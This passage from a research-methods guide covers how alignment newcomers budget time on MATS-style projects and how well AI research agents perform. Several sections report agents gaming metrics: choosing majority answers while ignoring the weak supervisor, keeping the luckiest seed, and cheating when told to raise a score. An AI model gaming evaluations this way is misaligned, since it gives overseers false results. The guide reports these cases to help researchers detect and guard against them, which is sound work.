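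Applicants should also check the rules on using LLMs, which vary. In his 2025 call for applicants, Nanda allowed AI writing but warned that he would reject anything that read like "LLM slop". The general rules in MATS's *Summer 2025* prohibited using LLMs for any part of an application unless a form or work test explicitly allowed it.

Since 2026, arXiv, the site where many researchers post papers before peer review, can also suspend authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output (CERN Courier, 2026). Such evidence includes made-up references and a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

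Made-up references are becoming easier to avoid. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references and found that specialised AI search tools almost never invent papers, because they retrieve real ones and check them with ordinary code. But the papers these tools cite may not support the claims they are cited for, so the newcomer still has to open each one and find the passage she is relying on.

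## Dividing the hours of a project, with and without AI agents

Nanda's MATS stream takes people from a 12-hour application task to a two-week sprint and then a 12-week project. In the round he announced in August 2025, applicants could spend up to 20 hours on the task and up to two more on the summary. General study beforehand didn't count toward the limit. The next phase was five weeks online, with three part-time weeks of learning techniques and trying mini-projects before the full-time sprint. Those who reached the final phase would work in person, still in pairs, and each pair would meet Nanda for an hour and a half a week.

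At 40 hours a week, the sprint takes each person 80 hours and the final phase 480, so each project is six or seven times as long as the one before. Twelve weeks is often too short to finish a paper, so many participants stay for another three to 12 months, and some write a second paper.

The general structure remains in place, though the exact figures for Nanda's stream may have changed since 2025. MATS describes its 2026 programme as 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research, with extensions of six to 12 months, and another mentor planned to interview people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda couldn't take on. Other streams divide the time differently. In one with many mentors, researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows have about a week to try some out before saying which they prefer.

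### What the publication record can show

Nanda says in his 2025 call for applicants that all recent participants in the 12-week phase had published a paper as joint first authors at a leading machine learning conference. He qualifies this to "almost all" in a footnote, and adds that many of his stream's 30 papers were too recent to have finished peer review.

This is an impressive record, but it is weak evidence for his method because he selects participants twice. The second selection is the bigger problem because he bases it largely on how well each person's sprint went. Someone who has just found a promising result in two weeks has a good chance of turning it into a paper in 12 more, under almost any competent supervisor. Suppose eight of the 32 people in a sprint would publish whatever advice they received, and the other 24 never would. If the sprint identified those eight perfectly,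 everyone in the final phase would publish even if that phase taught them nothing.

People who left after the sprint also did well. In the previous round, Nanda helped eight to ten of them write papers about their sprint projects, and five found other mentors at MATS. But they too had passed the first selection and received his help, so we can't tell from their success how much was due to talent and how much to teaching. A fairer comparison would be between people who narrowly reached the final eight and people who narrowly missed, since the two groups should be about equally able. Only a few people are near the line in each round, so collecting enough cases would take years.

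### Where two supervisors think the time goes

Nanda says researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on, while Perez, in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, expects execution to take the "vast majority" of it. Both descriptions could fit the same project. Suppose someone spends a week choosing between ideas, eight weeks running experiments and three weeks writing, and doesn't settle on a hypothesis until the end of week seven. Perez would count the eight weeks of experiments, two-thirds of the project, as execution, while Nanda would count the first seven weeks, more than half of it, as working out what is going on.

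The rest of the difference comes from the kind of work. Perez often sets the direction himself when a collaborator is new, so the newcomer starts with a question that someone else has already thought about. His experiments are also slower. He tries to keep them under about 16 hours, so a researcher can run one a night and get about 40 rounds of results in eight weeks. Someone who runs ten quick interpretability experiments a day gets 40 results in four days, and is more likely to lack a good question than data.

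Perez allows two to four weeks for writing a paper, which is a sixth to a third of a 12-week project. Some of that time goes to extra experiments, so the prose itself takes less time.

MATS fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway through the programme, which fits Nanda's estimate fairly well. But neither supervisor says his figure comes from logged hours. A newcomer can find her own figures by noting the stage next to each entry in her research log.

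### Three illustrative timetables

The timetables below are only illustrations. They combine the advice above with the limits on exploration from earlier sections, and nobody has tested them.

| | 20 hours | Two weeks | 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | 1 hour, from a published list | Half a day | 1 week, including quick trials |
| Exploring | 8 hours | 4 days | 3 weeks |
| Testing a hypothesis | 6 hours | 3 days | 4 weeks |
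| Writing up | 4 hours | 2 days | 3 weeks |
| In reserve | 1 hour | Half a day | 1 week |

If a test shows that the hypothesis was badly posed, the researcher can use the reserve to go back to exploring without taking time from the write-up. In the two shorter projects, choosing, exploring and the reserve add up to half the time, which is close to what Nanda describes. The share is a little lower in the 12-week project because a paper needs more tests and a good early result makes it worth testing for longer.

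In a 20-hour project, the researcher should choose a problem for which she can get a model and data running within the first hour. She has time to change problems once, at about hour five. After that, she should keep the problem and narrow the claim if necessary. In a two-week sprint, the halfway point is a good time to ask what she could test by Friday of the second week. In a 12-week project, she has time to change direction at the end of week four, but doing so in week eight would leave her only about four weeks for the new direction.

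Nanda's Othello project does not fit the first column. A published paper had supplied the problem, so Nanda spent the 20 hours exploring and testing, including wrong turns. The write-up took far longer, so distillation accounted for well over half of the project.

That was in 2023, for a public article that many people would read. An applicant with 20 hours in total needs a much shorter write-up, and should probably start no new experiments after about hour 15.

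### Agents with a score to raise

When Nanda set his 12-hour task in 2025, he strongly recommended using language models, so his limits already assumed some AI help. Since then, agents have become able to design and run long series of experiments by themselves.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

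The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they worked for 800 hours in total, several times as long as two people can work in a week, and could submit as many attempts as they liked. The unlimited attempts meant they were partly tuning their methods to the test, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in the full study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The results on new data are therefore more informative. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, the latter still twice the human result. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its own training system, it found no clear improvement.

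In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. On eight machine learning tasks, either a model or a human expert proposed experiments, and the same AI coder ran them all. Each attempt could use one processor for 40 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, so it would typically need about 17 hours of computing to match a score that took the expert 40. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it favours the model. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

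On a task like this, a person's idea may not even give agents a better starting point. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for fixing problems such as deception in small models. Agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. But the agents also did no better in 30 runs that started from a human idea than in 30 runs where they chose their own.

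In all three studies, people had already chosen the problem and a way to measure success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. Newcomers can now give agents most of what Perez calls execution once their project is mainly about raising a trustworthy score, but many alignment projects never reach that stage.

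### Agents with an open question

Arcadia Impact's alignment team built a system for running research agents, but the organization's own researchers hardly used it. According to *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026), most of the work on a project is done by the time it has a well-defined score. The team spends most of its time thinking through possible threats, designing experiments and deciding what the results mean. Agents were extremely good at building and running well-specified experiments, but very poor at interpreting results and choosing the next question.

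This seems to contradict *TasteVal*, where a model chose experiments better than experts did, but the tasks differed. In *TasteVal*, the best next experiment was whichever would raise the score, while Arcadia Impact's researchers had to decide what was worth knowing. Arcadia Impact also describes one team's experience with one system, and warns that some of the problems may come from that system's design.

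When the team told agents to improve a score, the agents often cheated. When the team told them to do good science and treat the score as an imperfect guide, they cheated less but ran too many controls on uninteresting things. The team kept adding instructions to prevent such problems, until preparing a task often took more effort than the results were worth.

Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere tested agents on something closer to a whole project. They gave the agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers and six days to answer them. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and that the papers' original authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

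The agents handled the literature, the software and hundreds of experiments without help, but their worst decisions were about when to quit. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the study's organisers thought the agents dropped promising directions too quickly, because of poor or artificial data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed approach afterwards, even when their own AI reviewers pointed out serious problems. Both finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent.

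Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Stronger models have come out since, including the one that did best in *TasteVal*.

Other evidence suggests that models are weaker at choosing questions than at answering them. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, 2026) found that strong models produce reasonable ideas but from a narrower range than people do. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

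Skill at choosing questions is hard to measure, because researchers don't always agree on which ones are good. Anthropic built a test from experienced researchers' preferences between 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, and estimated that researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model with unusual but excellent ideas could also do badly on such a test. For now, though, a newcomer has good reason to choose the question herself, or with a mentor, and let agents help her find out whether she can answer it.

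### Which stages get shorter

| Stage | What agents can speed up | What still takes the researcher's time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Searching papers, trying several ideas | Deciding which question matters |
| Exploring | Building datasets, varying prompts, making plots | Reading the results and noticing what is odd |
| Testing | Running controls, baselines and repeats | Deciding what would count against the claim |
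| Writing | Making figures, criticising drafts | Choosing the claims and checking the evidence |

Agents probably speed up testing the most. By then the newcomer has written down her hypothesis and what each explanation predicts, so she can give an agent a well-specified job. When she wanted to swap the end-of-turn markers between requests of different lengths, she could have described the swap in a paragraph and asked for the controls at the same time. Agents speed up exploring less, because she still has to understand the plots, and an agent can produce 50 in the time she takes to understand three.

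Agents save less time overall than the speed of the experiments suggests. Suppose a ten-day sprint includes five days of coding and waiting, and agents cut these to one. If checking the agents' work adds a day and a half, the sprint takes seven and a half days, so an 80% cut in coding and waiting shortens the project by only 25%.

Estimates of how long it takes to check agents' work vary. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. Arcadia Impact says that auditing its agents is hard and getting harder. Wen and colleagues were judging finished methods that each had a score, whereas Arcadia Impact also wanted to know what the agents had done throughout a run and whether it was good science. A newcomer can keep her checking manageable by asking for one experiment at a time, at least until she knows what kinds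 of mistakes her agent makes.

### Checks that agents make more important

An agent may find a way to raise a score without solving the problem. In the weak-to-strong study, one agent found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignored the weak teacher. Another trick was training with many random seeds (the numbers that set a run's random choices) and keeping the luckiest result. Wen and colleagues had tried to make their tests hard to exploit, but they had not predicted these tricks.

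The best defence is a final test on data that the agent has never seen and can't submit answers to. This won't catch everything, since some of the shortcuts on maths and coding also worked on the harder problems that Wen and colleagues had set aside for testing. The researcher also needs to read how the method works and check whether it does what she meant.

Agents can also mistake noise for progress. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Repeats take an agent little effort, so a newcomer can ask for three or more before she believes a small improvement is real.

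Writing predictions down first is useful for agents too. Chen and colleagues made each agent describe its method and the reasons for it in a short paper before training began, then froze the text so the agent couldn't revise its explanation later. A second AI compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they didn't match.

Weak evidence suggests that this habit improves the research itself. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for much longer between experiments, and it then often predicted numerical results and listed conditions for stopping an experiment. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. It also searched the literature more widely, so any improvement may not have come from the habit.

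### Do the 2025 time limits still fit?

Nanda's limits apply to the time a researcher spends without learning anything. Agents haven't made people learn much faster, so a researcher who has spent two hours of a mini-project reading results and learned nothing new should still change approach.

Hours are a poor unit for work that agents do alone, because agents might run three experiments in two hours, or a hundred. The formula for the best time limit gives a rough idea of how much agents should shorten it. With a success rate of 0.5 a day for sound approaches and half a day to set each one up, the limit was 1.6 days. If agents tripled the success rate and halved the set-up time, it would fall to about five working hours.

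This holds only if the failures come from the approach itself. An agent can repeat the same bug in 40 experiments, so the newcomer should read at least one failed run in full before counting a batch of failures against an approach.

She can also avoid some of these decisions by trying several approaches at once. In the weak-to-strong study, agents made much faster progress when each had a different starting point, even a vague one. Otherwise, they soon converged on similar ideas. Chen and colleagues found no such link between variety and progress, so the benefit may depend on the problem. Still, a newcomer with three agents loses little by giving each a different approach.

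She shouldn't let the agents decide when to quit. The agents in the six-day study gave up on ambitious ideas too early, and Fable 5.1 rarely abandoned an experiment unless there was a bug. Before starting a run, she can write down what result would end it. She should also look at the work within the first few hours and ask which ideas the agent has dropped and why. Perez's routine of checking results each morning suits one experiment a night, but an agent can run a whole series overnight, all based on a mistake in the first experiment.

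Making agents follow the stages in order may be a bad idea. In development runs, Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse with a fixed sequence of steps, from proposing ideas to analysing results, than with none. Without a fixed sequence, the agents designed quick tests of an idea's main assumption before committing to full training, much as Steinhardt recommends. The finding fits Nanda's description of the stages as a cycle, though it didn't come from a full-scale comparison and it concerned agents rather than people.

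Two weeks still seems a reasonable maximum for a sprint. If agents run most of the experiments, a newcomer could aim to finish exploring by day three instead of day five, and hold a first post-mortem after a week. She should keep the two days for writing, since that is when she is most likely to find the agents' mistakes. More exact figures would soon be out of date. By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, though the quality of their final results has improved much more slowly.

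AI agents won't shorten a 12-hour application task, because the organiser sets the hours. If every applicant can use an agent to run experiments, a long list of results will probably impress a mentor less than it did in 2025, and a well-chosen question with careful checks will matter more.
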